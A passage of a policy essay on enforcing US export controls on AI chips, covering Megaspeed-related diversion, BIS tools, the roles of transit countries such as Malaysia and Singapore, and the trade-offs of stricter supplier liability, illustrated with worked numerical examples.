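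One of the newly listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent money to Megaspeed through Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and says that Apex never diverted controlled chips. Either way, a lender with that much at stake normally wants to know what the borrower owns and who its customers are, so loan documents could help investigators, as the financing papers for the Shanghai server helped Bloomberg.

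### Enforcement across borders

US agents can't search a warehouse in Singapore on their own authority, so BIS mostly puts pressure on the warehouse's suppliers, which it does publicly when it adds a company to the Entity List. McGuire argues in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) that the Megaspeed entry is nearly useless because BIS did not attach a special version of the foreign direct product rule, which would have extended the entry to more foreign-made chips. If he is right, the entry adds little to the country-based licence requirements that buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand have faced since 19 November.

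BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular product, customer or destination. The letter takes effect at once, without a public rule, and the recipient can no longer claim that it didn't know. BIS used one in April 2025 to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chips going to China. A letter is quicker to issue than a change to the regulations, but it binds only the company that receives it. If BIS writes to one server maker about a suspicious customer, the customer can still order from another. The letters are usually private, so outsiders can't easily judge whether BIS treats competitors alike.

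Transit countries have the police powers that BIS lacks. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for high-performance US chips leaving or passing through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. The Gigabyte server reached Malaysia months later and still ended up in Shanghai. The government later admitted that it has no specific law against re-exporting such chips, which suggests that the permit rule is hard to enforce against someone who doesn't apply for a permit. Under its planned disclosure law, officials would at least know which data centres are supposed to have controlled chips.

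In February 2025 Singapore used its own fraud law to charge three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in a case involving about $390 million of servers. This approach suits a country that doesn't want to enforce US law, because lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore wherever the servers go. But it depends on a false statement, so a buyer that made no promise about resale would be harder to convict.

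#### Why a transit country might look away

The transit country gains jobs, rents and investment from data centres and pays for the policing, while most of the harm from diverted chips falls on others. Suppose, using invented figures, that strict enforcement costs Malaysia $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of US restrictions that would cost it $2 billion. Enforcement is worth the money if it lowers that chance by more than 2.5 percentage points (50/2,000). If the US would impose the restrictions whatever Malaysia did, Malaysia would gain nothing from the spending.

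The November rule may therefore have a mixed effect. It shows transit countries that they can lose easy access to chips, but it also covers Singapore, which had already brought prosecutions. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't set out the evidence for each country. A government that doesn't know why it is on the list can't easily work out how to get off it. Published criteria and a review date would give listed governments more reason to fund enforcement.

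Cooperation also has to be mutual. Singapore asked the United States for help with its own Megaspeed investigation in September 2025 and says it received only "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. Singapore could question the company and search its premises, but it needed American sales records to know which servers to look for.

### Should suppliers answer for their customers?

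When a licensed or licence-free sale leads to diversion, the supplier's liability usually depends on what it knew. Stricter liability would make the supplier pay for some or all of these diversions even if it knew nothing about them.

One reason to hold suppliers liable even for diversion they didn't know about is that they can check customers earlier than inspectors can. Nvidia or a server maker can ask for a customer's electricity contract before shipping, while a BIS officer with 26 cases may first hear of the customer a year later. Such liability also removes the reward for staying ignorant, because a company that would have to pay either way has a reason to find the problem before the sale. Fining a large supplier also has an effect because it can pay, unlike an empty shell company.

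Higher penalties will also lead suppliers to refuse more lawful buyers. Suppose a server maker earns $5 million on a $50 million order and faces a $100 million penalty if the servers are diverted and someone traces them, which happens in 20% of diversions. The maker is better off refusing the order if the chance of diversion is above 25%, since 25% × 20% × $100 million = $5 million. Three out of four buyers at that cut-off are lawful. If Congress doubled the maximum penalty, the cut-off would fall to 12.5%, and seven out of eight buyers there would be lawful. Refusing them may be justified if a diversion does enough harm, but the lawful buyers get no compensation. They are likely to be new companies, companies in transit countries and others with little history.

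Strict liability can also discourage a supplier from looking for diversion after the sale, because whatever it finds could cost it $100 million. The discount for companies that report themselves partly corrects this. Bosch's penalty was half the value of its sales, when it could have been twice that value. The discount works only if suppliers believe that investigators would probably have found the problem anyway.

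Small suppliers would find stricter rules hardest to follow. Lambda, for example, had no written compliance procedures or trained staff. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that BIS is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, which makes compliance harder. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* also reports that government training has slowed and that pending bills could raise fines further. However, according to BIS's annual report, its staff answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in the 2025 fiscal year, 4,755 more than the year before. The increase may reflect more engagement with industry, but it could also mean that more exporters were confused.

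A middle course would make suppliers liable for diversion unless they had carried out specified checks, such as visiting the site and confirming its power supply and the source of the buyer's money. Honest suppliers would know what they had to do, and they could sell to an unfamiliar buyer that passed. But staff may do the checks mechanically, as banks seem to do when they check shell companies. The list would need to change as diverters learned to satisfy it, and a supplier that ignored an obvious warning should still be liable even if it had done every check.

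Another option is to require a deposit from the buyer. If the shell company in the first example had to leave $50 million on deposit until inspectors confirmed where the chips were, it would have $55 million to lose instead of $5 million, and the threshold would fall from 86% to 35%. Nobody would have to find its owner or win a case abroad to collect the money. But at 5% interest, the deposit would cost a lawful buyer $2.5 million a year, which a large cloud company could afford much more easily than a start-up or a university.
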